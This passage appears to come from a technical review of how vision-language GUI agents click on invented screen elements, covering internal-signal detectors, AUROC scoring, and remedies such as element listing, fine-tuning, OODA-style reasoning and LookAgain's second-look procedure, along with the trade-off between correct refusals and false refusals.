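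A single mistake of this kind can ruin a task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave three models simple web tasks of up to six clicks and falsified the text only at the first step. On tasks that normally took one click, the models recovered 41 to 63 percent of the time. On tasks that took two or more, models that followed the false text at the first step recovered at most 3 percent of the time, even though every later observation was accurate. The wrong click had taken them to a state they rarely got back from. Models might recover more often in longer tasks with an undo button.

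Telling the models to trust the screenshot hardly changed their clicks. Another safeguard crops the part of the screen the agent is about to click and checks whether it shows the target. This stopped all clicks on ghost elements, which had happened in 69 to 95 percent of cases, but the agents still failed most tasks because they refused to act. When the check also searched the rest of the screen for the real target, the agents clicked on ghost elements in only 3 to 7 percent of cases, and their overall error rate fell from 76–99 percent to 46–66 percent. This took about two extra model queries per action.

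## Telling from a model's internal signals that an object was invented

Checking each click with extra model queries slows an agent down. It would be faster to use numbers the model already computes, such as the probability of each token and how strongly each token attends to the image. If these numbers differ between real and invented objects, a program could flag an invented object as soon as the model names it.

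### Scoring a detector

Researchers usually test such detectors on captions. A model describes photographs, CHAIR labels each object it names as real or invented, and the detector gives each object a score. A higher score means the object is more likely to be invented.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen invented object scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose a caption names two invented objects, a fork (score 0.8) and a cup (0.4), and three real ones, a table (0.6), a chair (0.3) and a plate (0.1). There are six ways to pair an invented object with a real one. The fork scores higher than all three real objects and the cup scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83 percent. Random scores would give 50 percent on average.

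Accuracy is less informative than AUROC because most of the objects a model names are real. In one *HaloProbe* test, a detector given only random noise as input was right 84.6 percent of the time, but its AUROC was 50.1 percent, which is about chance.

Many of a detector's flags can be false alarms even when its AUROC is high, just as most refusals can be wrong when absent targets are rare. At an AUROC of about 88 percent, a detector might catch 80 percent of invented objects but also flag 20 percent of real ones.

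### The probability of the object's word

The simplest signal is the probability p that the model assigned to the object's first token. The score is −log p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 1.61 when p is 0.2. A related signal, entropy, measures how widely the model spread its probability over all possible tokens.

Token probability and entropy are weak signals of whether an object in a caption was invented. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 5,000 COCO photographs with six open models and found an average AUROC of 70.3 percent for token probability and 71.9 percent for entropy. One likely reason is that a model can identify a sofa clearly and still split probability between "sofa" and "couch". A strong semantic prior can also make an invented object's name very probable.

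Entropy works better on yes-or-no questions, where the choice of words matters less. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC for entropy of 81 to 83 percent on POPE for three models, compared with 62 to 73 percent on captions.

### Shifting attention and masked images

Wen and colleagues propose a detector, published in September 2026, that follows the model's attention from layer to layer. It works in five steps:

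1. For each layer, it averages the attention heads to find how the object's token divides its attention among the image tokens.
2. It measures how much this division changes between each layer and the next.
3. It finds the largest change, takes the attention map from the layer just before it, and covers the most-attended 30 percent of the image in grey.
4. It runs the model again on the masked image, with the same text so far, and records the new probability of the object's token.
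5. A small trained network combines the changes in attention with the probabilities before and after masking.

The measure of change is KL divergence. If pᵢ(x) is the share of attention that image token x gets in layer i, the change is

Kᵢ = Σ pᵢ(x) log(pᵢ(x) / pᵢ₋₁(x))

If an image has only two tokens and attention moves from an even split to 90 and 10 percent, the change is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention shifted more for invented objects than for real ones, mainly around layers 8 to 16.

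The masking step assumes that covering a real dog makes the word "dog" less probable, while the word for an object that comes from the language prior is less affected. This assumption may fail when something visible prompts the invention. If a taxi leads the model to mention a suitcase, covering the taxi could also make "suitcase" less probable.

The results suggest that masking contributes little. AUROC in percent:

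| Test | Signals | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | Entropy | 72.6 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| COCO captions | Probabilities with masking | 72.8 | 66.1 | 57.8 |
| COCO captions | Attention shifts | 85.7 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| COCO captions | Full detector | 87.4 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| POPE | Entropy | 81.1 | 80.8 | 83.2 |
| POPE | Full detector | 81.4 | 82.5 | 81.1 |

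Masking requires a second run of the model but adds only 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points over the attention shifts alone. On POPE, the full detector is hardly better than entropy.

The detector also performs worse on unfamiliar data. Wen and colleagues trained it on POPE and tested it on photographs from another collection, Pascal VOC, and then did the reverse. AUROC was 4.5 to 10.2 points lower than when the training and test data came from the same source. In five of the six comparisons, entropy, which needs no training, had a higher AUROC than the detector.

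### HaloProbe

A simpler attention signal is the total attention that an object's token gives to the image. This total is higher on average for real objects, partly because of the repeated mentions described earlier. *HaloProbe*, published in April 2026, shows that the average also depends on where objects appear in the caption. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late. When tokens at the same position are compared, those for invented objects attend to the image at least as much as those for real ones at most positions.

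Suppose attention early in a caption is 0.30 for real objects and 0.32 for invented ones, and late in the caption it is 0.10 and 0.12. Invented objects get more attention in both parts of the caption. But if 80 percent of real objects and only 20 percent of invented ones come early, real objects have the higher overall average, 0.26 compared with 0.16. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

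The detector therefore separates external features from internal ones. The external features are the word's position in the caption, how often the object has come up, and whether this is its first mention. The internal features include three measures of the model's confidence and, for each of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, how strong and how spread out its attention to the image is.

Two small networks then estimate the probability that an object is real. The first, f, uses all the features, but its training data contain equal numbers of real and invented objects for each combination of external features. It therefore can't simply learn that late objects are usually invented. The second, g, uses only position and repetition, and learns how often such objects are real in ordinary captions. The detector combines them as follows:

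p(real) = f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

This is Bayes' rule, as in the back-button example, with g as the prior. If f is 0.3 for an object early in the caption, where g is 0.95, the result is 0.89. Late in the caption, where g might be 0.6, the same f gives 0.39, and the detector flags the object.

*HaloProbe* reports an AUROC of 93.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5, 91.8 for Shikra and 93.6 for MiniGPT-4, all models from 2023. Most of this performance comes from the individual attention heads. With LLaVA, replacing the attention features with random noise lowered the AUROC to 82.8 percent, while replacing all the external features lowered it only to 92.1. Correcting for how often objects are invented also adds little on ordinary captions, since a single network trained without the correction scored 92.2 percent.

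The correction helps more when captions break the usual pattern. In a test where captions had invented objects near the beginning and real ones near the end, the full detector was right 62.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for an ordinarily trained detector. Both results are poor, since guessing would be right half the time.

The detector can still help correct captions. When GPT-5 deleted the objects the detector had flagged, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 51.6 to 17.6 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8 to 12.2 percent for the newer Qwen3-VL. F1 for the objects mentioned hardly changed, so the deletions were not indiscriminate.

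### How robust the signals are

Chen and colleagues published their study of robustness in October 2026. They tested seven detectors that need neither training nor a second run of the model, so they did not include HaloProbe or the masking method. They compared the detectors with a rule that ignores the image and assumes that the later an object appears in the caption, the more likely it is to be invented. Average AUROC for the six models, in percent, on COCO and on another photograph collection, Objects365:

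| Detector | What it measures | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How improbable the object's token was | 70.3 | 63.9 |
| Entropy | How widely the model spread its probability | 71.9 | 64.4 |
| Internal Confidence | How strongly any part of the image predicts the object's name | 76.2 | 66.9 |
| Contextual Lens | How closely the token's internal vector matches any part of the image | 73.2 | 61.8 |
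| GLSim | How closely that vector matches relevant parts of the image and the end of the prompt | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| SVAR | Total attention to the image | 81.3 | 70.1 |
| PAS | Total attention to earlier words in the caption | 81.2 | 68.6 |
| Position rule | How late the object appears | 79.7 | 66.0 |

On COCO, only SVAR and PAS beat the position rule, by less than two points. On Objects365, all seven detectors scored 6 to 13 points lower than on COCO, but the position rule dropped by 14. Some of the internal signals therefore carry information that position lacks.

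Chen and colleagues edited LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions to test whether the detectors rely on an object's position in the text. They deleted the sentences before an object or replaced them with filler such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." Both edits remove the original content before the object, but only deletion moves the object much closer to the start. By this comparison, position accounted for about 98 percent of the drop in PAS's scores after deletion, 93 percent for SVAR, 67 percent for GLSim and 20 percent for Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence doesn't use the caption's text, so the edits can't affect it.

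In another test, they kept the captions but replaced each photograph with a blank grey image. A detector that checks objects against the photograph should then fail. Token probability, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, and GLSim and Contextual Lens fell almost that far. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance, so they were apparently detecting words that come late in the caption rather than objects missing from the photograph. With Qwen3-VL, both depended more on the image.

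The position shortcut stops working if the caption describes objects in a different order. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, it invented objects much earlier in the caption, and SVAR and PAS performed close to chance. Both methods also did worse with Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, but the drop was smaller.

The five detectors that use internal activity were clearly better than token probability and entropy at catching invented objects that remained the model's most likely next word even with the blank image. Their persistence without the original image suggests that these objects came from the language prior. The detectors had no consistent advantage on the other inventions, which probably include more errors of perception. If the model has misread the image, a detector that relies on the model's internal representation of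 the image may repeat the mistake.

These findings also make the masking method's results harder to interpret, because Wen and colleagues did not compare the method with a position rule. In Chen and colleagues' test, position divided by caption length had an AUROC of 84.7 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, not far below the masking method's 87.4. The two studies used different maximum caption lengths, so the gap is approximate. Position can't help with one-word answers to POPE questions, and on those the masking method had almost no advantage over entropy.

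Combining signals seems more promising. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a simple classifier that used position and all seven detectors reached an AUROC of 89 percent, compared with 83 percent for position alone.

### How sharply a model chooses coordinates

A model that locates an icon on a screen may output only coordinates, so there is no object name to score. Tao and colleagues use the digits instead. In the answer [0.71, 0.23], the 7 and the 2 largely determine the position. If the model is confident in the first of these digits, 7 should have the highest probability, followed by 6 and 8. Their Peak Sharpness Score is meant to capture this pattern.

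The score takes the model's values v₀ to v₉ for the ten digits, finds the highest value, m, and calculates the average slope up to this peak and down from it. It weights the two slopes by the number of steps on each side and multiplies the result by m and a constant. But the steps on each side cancel except at the ends, so unless the peak is at 0 or 9, the published formula reduces to

PSS = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

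The score therefore ignores the neighbouring digits and in practice mostly measures the height of the peak. If the values are probabilities and a model gives 0.7 to the digit 7, the score is 0.49 whether the model splits the remaining 0.3 between 6 and 8 or gives it all to 2.

Tao and colleagues use the score with four types of prediction:

- **Correct:** the point is inside the target.
- **Biased:** the point is just outside the target.
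- **Misleading:** the point is in or near another icon.
- **Confusion:** the point is not near any icon.

To study these types, they placed rarely seen icons at random on Windows wallpapers and asked two small models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, to find one of them. Although the task was simple, the models did worse than on ordinary screens. Many of their errors were near misses, and few of the predicted points were far from every icon.

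They calculated the sharpness scores on a different test, ScreenSpot, which uses ordinary phone, computer and web screens. ScreenSpot marks only the target, so misleading and confusion errors had to share a category. The average scores were:

| Model | Correct | Biased | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

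The scores vary widely within each category, with standard deviations of about 0.3. Tao and colleagues don't report an AUROC, but if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the AUROC for telling correct answers from "other errors" would be about 52 percent for Qwen2-VL, 66 for ShowUI and 76 for UGround. Ordinary perplexity also rose across the four categories, from 1.12 for correct answers to 1.33 for confusion errors, so the special score may not be necessary.

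Neither test included absent targets, so although a confusion error might look like an invented icon, the requested icon was always on the screen. The score might also miss invented elements. A model with a strong prior for a back arrow in the top-left corner could output coordinates there with high confidence even if the corner is empty.

### Beyond captions and older models

Most of the evidence comes from captions of everyday photographs written by small open models, often LLaVA-1.5 from 2023. Chen and colleagues also tested two newer models. The best detector had an AUROC of 79.7 percent on Qwen3.5-9B and 78.3 percent on InternVL3.5-8B, only 1 to 2 points above a position rule. Larger commercial models may behave differently, and outside researchers generally can't test them the same way because the companies don't release the models' attention values.

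Results from captions may also not carry over to screens. A grounding model often outputs only one pair of coordinates, so the tendency of invented objects to appear late in long captions doesn't apply. A direct test would ask a model to locate both present and absent elements, as VenusBench-GD does, and measure how well its attention or the probabilities of its coordinate digits separate the two.

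## Getting a model to report that something is absent

A detector that reads a model's internal signals can flag an invented object only after the model has named it. It would be better for the model itself to answer that the element is missing. NoLan corrects token scores to change how the model weighs the image, and VisionWeaver combines encoders to change how the model processes it, but neither trains the model to give that answer.

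### When clicking pays

A model has a reason to refuse only if clicking can cost it something. Suppose a correct click earns 1 point, a click on an absent target costs c points, and a refusal earns nothing. If the target is present with probability p, and the model always hits a target that is present, the average reward for clicking is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than zero when

p > c / (1 + c)

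If a wrong click carries no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is zero and the model should always click. At c = 1 it should click only if the target is more than 50 percent likely to be there, and at c = 4 only if it is more than 80 percent likely. In the earlier example, the back button had a 79 percent chance of being present, so the model should click at c = 1 and refuse at c = 4.

If every requested element in the training data exists, the model is never penalized for clicking on an absent target, so the penalty c is in effect zero. The model also learns that p, the probability that the target exists, is always 1.

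### Training without absent targets

*T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on such data. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 346,000 examples extracted automatically from software tutorial videos. Their method also produced examples with absent targets, but they left these out of the training data. On OSWorld-G, the model's accuracy on the 510 targets that were present rose from 62.4 to 68.0 percent after training. The model refused 3 of the 54 impossible instructions before training and none afterward.

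The result fits the theory, but a drop from three refusals to none could be chance. The two models also received different prompts.

A comparison in *LookAgain* suggests that a model can keep some ability to refuse absent targets after training on data that has none. Zhang, Meng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to locate elements in a single step, once with absent targets and once without. The version trained without them scored 66.6 percent on VenusBench-GD, which includes absent targets. If it had never refused, it would have needed to locate 78 percent of the present targets to reach that score, and the best model in the comparison located 73.7 percent. Even if it had matched that model, it would have had to refuse about a quarter of the absent targets.

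Training a model on examples where the target is absent doesn't guarantee that it will refuse. JEDI rarely refused, despite the millions of mismatched examples in its training data. The examples matter, but so do the prompt, the answer format and what the model learned earlier.

### Listing the elements first

The simplest remedy needs no training. Zhang and colleagues, who built GUI-HalluBench, prompted the model to list every icon and piece of text on the screen with its coordinates, then use the list to find the target. In their example, Qwen3-VL-8B chose "Search by title" when asked for "Search by certain field". With the new prompt, it listed the elements and chose correctly.

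A list could also help with absent targets, because the model can check whether the requested name is on it. But the new prompt still allows only coordinates as output, so a model that followed it literally could not write out the list or refuse.

The prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average on GUI-HalluBench from 66.0 to 67.7 percent. That average combines confusable and absent targets. The table separates the two, and also covers the fine-tuning described below. All figures are gains in percentage points over the original model:

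| Model and remedy | Confusable, English | Absent, English | Confusable, Chinese | Absent, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, list first | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Computer Use, list first | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, list first | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, list first | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, fine-tuned | 10.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

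Listing helped more with confusable targets than with absent ones for all four models in both languages, although Zhang and colleagues write that it helps particularly with rejection. With listing, Qwen3-VL-8B rejected only about eight more of the roughly 1,200 absent targets. Across the four models and two languages, each gain on absent targets is small enough to be due to chance, although all eight are positive.

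It is also unclear whether the list itself causes the improvement. GPT-4o's lists are mostly wrong, yet its gains in English are about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B's. Writing a longer answer before choosing may help even when the list is inaccurate.

Listing every element makes the answer much longer. One of the benchmark's example screens has 43 elements. At roughly 25 tokens per entry, the list would take about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 20 for a single box.

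### Fine-tuning on labelled hallucinations

Zhang and colleagues' second remedy is further training. They collected 20,000 new screens, half in English and half in Chinese, and annotated the elements on each. As in the benchmark, several models suggested confusable or absent targets, but one person rather than three checked each label. This produced 10,000 screens with hallucination labels.

They mixed these with about 1.2 million public examples, most of them ordinary requests to locate something. The labelled cases made up less than 1 percent of the mix. They froze the vision encoder and the connector, and trained only a small set of weights added to the language model.

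Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose to 73.0 percent. Its rejection rate rose from 67.8 to 74.3 percent in English and from 69.6 to 76.9 percent in Chinese. Its accuracy on confusable targets rose by about as much. For InternVL3.5-8B, the gain on absent targets was smaller. Because the encoder stayed the same, the improvement must come from better use of the visual information the models already received.

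Zhang and colleagues did not test the parts of the mix separately. The public examples could explain much of the gain on confusable targets. The labelled cases probably account for most of the extra rejections, because ordinary location requests do not train a model to refuse. Part of that increase may also be specific to this benchmark, since the same procedure generated the absent targets for training and testing.

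Better parsing seems to contribute less. After training, 58.2 percent of the English elements InternVL3.5-8B listed matched real ones, up from 20.4 percent, but its English rejection rate rose by only 3.9 points. If poor parsing were the main cause of invented targets, the rejection rate should have risen more.

### Observe, orient, decide, act

For agents, Jin and colleagues tried to reduce hallucinations by changing how the model reasons before each action. They adapted the "OODA loop", a decision-making scheme whose initials stand for observe, orient, decide and act. At each step, the model does the following:

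1. **Observe:** it describes what is visible on the screen.
2. **Orient:** it relates the screen to the task.
3. **Decide:** it works out the next action.
4. **Act:** it gives the action, checks it against its own reasoning, and summarises the step for later use.

In the first step, the model must state what is on the screen before it chooses a button. At this step, the trained model in HalluClear's main example did not invent a back arrow.

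The training used only 9,000 examples from three public datasets. The agent first learned to imitate reasoning that a larger model, Qwen3-VL-Max, had written for each example. The second stage used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent writes several answers to the same request and training makes the above-average ones more likely.

In this second stage, the agent earns up to two points for following the format. It earns another point if the type of action is right, and only then can it earn up to one more for the details. When the correct action is a click, a click on empty space therefore earns one point for the action, and any other type of action earns none. No part of the reward is specifically for reporting that an element is absent. Clicking an invented button lowers the agent's reward mainly when the correct action isn't a click,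 as with the back command.

Overall hallucination rates still fell sharply. Jin and colleagues also trained agents with only some of the components, which shows how much each one added. The rates, in percent, come from Gemini 3 Flash, their most accurate judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.54 | 41.27 |
| Imitation without the OODA steps | 39.17 | 35.80 |
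| Imitation with the OODA steps | 29.33 | 29.13 |
| OODA steps and reinforcement learning | 24.98 | 21.73 |

More than half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's improvement came from ordinary imitation, and the OODA steps added a further 9.8 percentage points. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was already specialised for operating screens, the three components contributed more equally, though reinforcement learning added the most.

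These rates cover all eight of HalluClear's error types, so they don't show how much less often the agents invented elements. According to Jin and colleagues, the training greatly reduced relation errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and instruction and context errors in the specialised agents. Those errors could fall sharply with little change in existence errors.

Testing on error-prone queries may also exaggerate the improvement. If the queries were chosen because the original agents got them wrong, a retrained agent could score better simply by making different mistakes.

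The agents became more accurate as well as more cautious. On AndroidControl, a dataset of phone tasks, the share of steps Qwen2.5-VL-7B got right rose from 47.2 to 66.7 percent in the setting where it received only the overall goal of a task.

### Making absence an explicit answer

Another approach is to ask about presence directly. Xie, Fei and colleagues did this when they built their training data. A tutorial video shows someone clicking a menu item, but the menu may already have closed in the frame that the software extracts. An ordinary grounding model might give coordinates anyway, which would put false positions into the data. Their procedure has three stages:

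1. Qwen3.7-Plus looks at the full frame and returns a field for whether the target is present, its coordinates and a confidence score. The prompt encourages it to propose any plausible match.
2. If the confidence is below 0.6, a second model sees only the area around the proposed point and answers whether the target is there.
3. If either model reports that the target is absent, Qwen3.7-Plus examines the full frame again. This time it reasons first, and the prompt tells it to assume that the target is probably missing.

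If the last stage also reports absence, the procedure discards the click. This strict standard makes sense for building a dataset, because losing one example does little harm, while a false position can mislead a model trained on it. It corresponds to a high c in the threshold.

However, the procedure skips the other checks when the first answer has a confidence of 0.6 or more, so a model strongly biased toward predicting a close button in the corner could still report one that isn't there.

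*Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), another system for turning videos into training data, has Gemini 3 Pro examine three frames for each action, taken at the moment of the action, half a second before and half a second after. The system uses the first frame in which the model judges that the target can be located, so a "no" only makes the system try another frame. In a manual check of 200 actions, more than 95 percent had accurate details.

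That figure covers the whole procedure, and it doesn't show how often Gemini rejected frames in which the target was visible. Xie, Fei and colleagues don't test their presence field separately either. Both designs are sensible, but these results don't show how much the explicit question helps.

The best evidence for checking feasibility separately comes from *MEGA-GUI*, described earlier. With its feasibility check, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about 30 percentage points more of the impossible instructions, but it also wrongly refused about 6 percent of the possible ones. Such a check requires an extra model call for every request.

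A separate check can work without a vision-language model. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent repeat a task it has already completed. The system stores a small picture of each element the agent clicked and searches the new screen for it. It accepts a match only if the similarity is at least 0.78 on a scale up to 1, and at least 0.02 higher than at the next-best location. Otherwise it doesn't click. Like a conventional detector, it has a threshold that a user can adjust.

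Zhao and colleagues tested the check that decides whether a stored task can start. It wrongly rejected 1 of 50 suitable screens and wrongly accepted 11 of 50 unsuitable ones, even though most of the unsuitable screens came from a different application. The method also works only for elements that the agent has clicked before.

### A second look at the proposed location

LookAgain, published in August 2026, combines an explicit way to refuse with a closer view of the screen. The model has two commands, "locate" and "confirm", and uses them as follows:

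1. It gives a box with "locate".
2. The software marks the centre of the box with a red dot and returns a 512-by-512-pixel close-up of that area.
3. The model examines the close-up and either proposes another box or ends the search with "confirm".
4. "Confirm" takes one of two values. "Success" accepts the latest box, and "failed" reports that the instruction cannot be carried out on this screen.

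The close-up can show that the dot is not on the requested icon, but the model still has to judge from the full screenshot whether the icon is anywhere else on the screen.

The procedure doesn't necessarily help models that haven't been trained to use it. On a version of OSWorld-G with clearer instructions, it helped Gemini 3.1 Pro but made Qwen3-VL-8B worse, because Qwen often replaced correct locations with wrong ones. Zhang, Meng and colleagues therefore first trained Qwen to imitate examples written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept only examples that ended with a correct location, so this stage apparently included no refusals. They then trained Qwen by reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding correct locations and correct refusals equally.

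The results after each stage fit this description. The imitation stage raised accuracy on UI-Vision, a desktop benchmark, from 23.3 to 37.5 percent, but lowered the overall score on VenusBench-GD from 61.5 to 60.6. The second stage raised the VenusBench-GD score to 69.8. The model may have lost some of its ability to refuse in the first stage and regained it in the second, but Zhang, Meng and colleagues don't report refusals separately for this comparison.

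They also compared the full method with reinforcement learning on single-step answers. Accuracy in percent:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | VenusBench-GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 | 23.3 | 61.5 |
| Single step, no absent targets in training | 55.7 | 31.9 | 66.6 |
| Single step, with absent targets in training | 47.6 | 26.2 | 65.4 |
| LookAgain | 60.2 | 38.8 | 69.8 |

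Adding absent targets to single-step training lowered the scores on all three benchmarks, even VenusBench-GD, where refusals can earn points. LookAgain scored higher than both single-step versions on every benchmark. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, LookAgain raised the VenusBench-GD score from 59.2 to 72.1 percent, while single-step training with absent targets raised it to 61.8.

The second look probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. LookAgain was also trained on Gemini's examples, and the single-step versions apparently were not. On UI-Vision, the imitation stage alone accounts for almost all of the gain. A fairer test would train the single-step version on comparable examples first.

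Each extra look also takes time. A 512-by-512 close-up adds 256 tokens if each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the model must also write another round of reasoning. LookAgain takes more looks when the target is small, which is when a close-up should help most.

### Does the training only teach more refusals?

The main objection to these methods is that a model may learn to refuse more often without getting better at telling when something is absent. The reward in LookAgain shows how this could happen. Suppose the model has a chance q of hitting a target that is present. Clicking then earns p × q on average and refusing earns 1 − p, so clicking pays only when

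p > 1 / (1 + q)

If the model always hits a target that is present, refusing is the better choice unless the target is at least 50 percent likely to be there. That threshold is much higher for difficult targets. In Xie, Fei and colleagues' test, the original Qwen3-VL-8B hit only 20.7 percent of the icons in ScreenSpot-Pro. At that accuracy, the threshold is 83 percent, so the model would learn to refuse difficult requests as well as impossible ones.

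This could explain why single-step training with absent targets did so badly on ScreenSpot-Pro, where every target is present. If false refusals caused the whole 8.1-percentage-point gap between the two single-step versions, they replaced about one in seven answers that would otherwise have been correct. A close-up should reduce the problem by making a hit more likely.

LookAgain's improvement on both present and absent targets counts against this objection. Because LookAgain-8B located 74.7 percent of OSWorld-G's present targets, its false refusal rate on them can be at most 25.3 percent. The fine-tuned models also improved on both kinds of target in GUI-HalluBench.

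But higher accuracy can hide an increase in false refusals. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for elements that are present:

| | Located correctly | Clicked in the wrong place | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| After training | 66 | 14 | 20 |

Accuracy rises from 60 to 66 percent even though the false refusal rate quadruples. To rule out a hidden rise in false refusals, a study has to count refusals and wrong clicks separately, as *MEGA-GUI* does for its feasibility check.

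A user might still prefer the second model. If a correct click adds one point and a wrong click subtracts one, its total score rises from 60 − 35 = 25 to 66 − 14 = 52, because most of the new refusals replaced wrong clicks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the single-step model trained to refuse lost 8.1 correct clicks per 100 requests, so under the same scoring it would be the better choice only if it also made at least 8.1 fewer wrong clicks.
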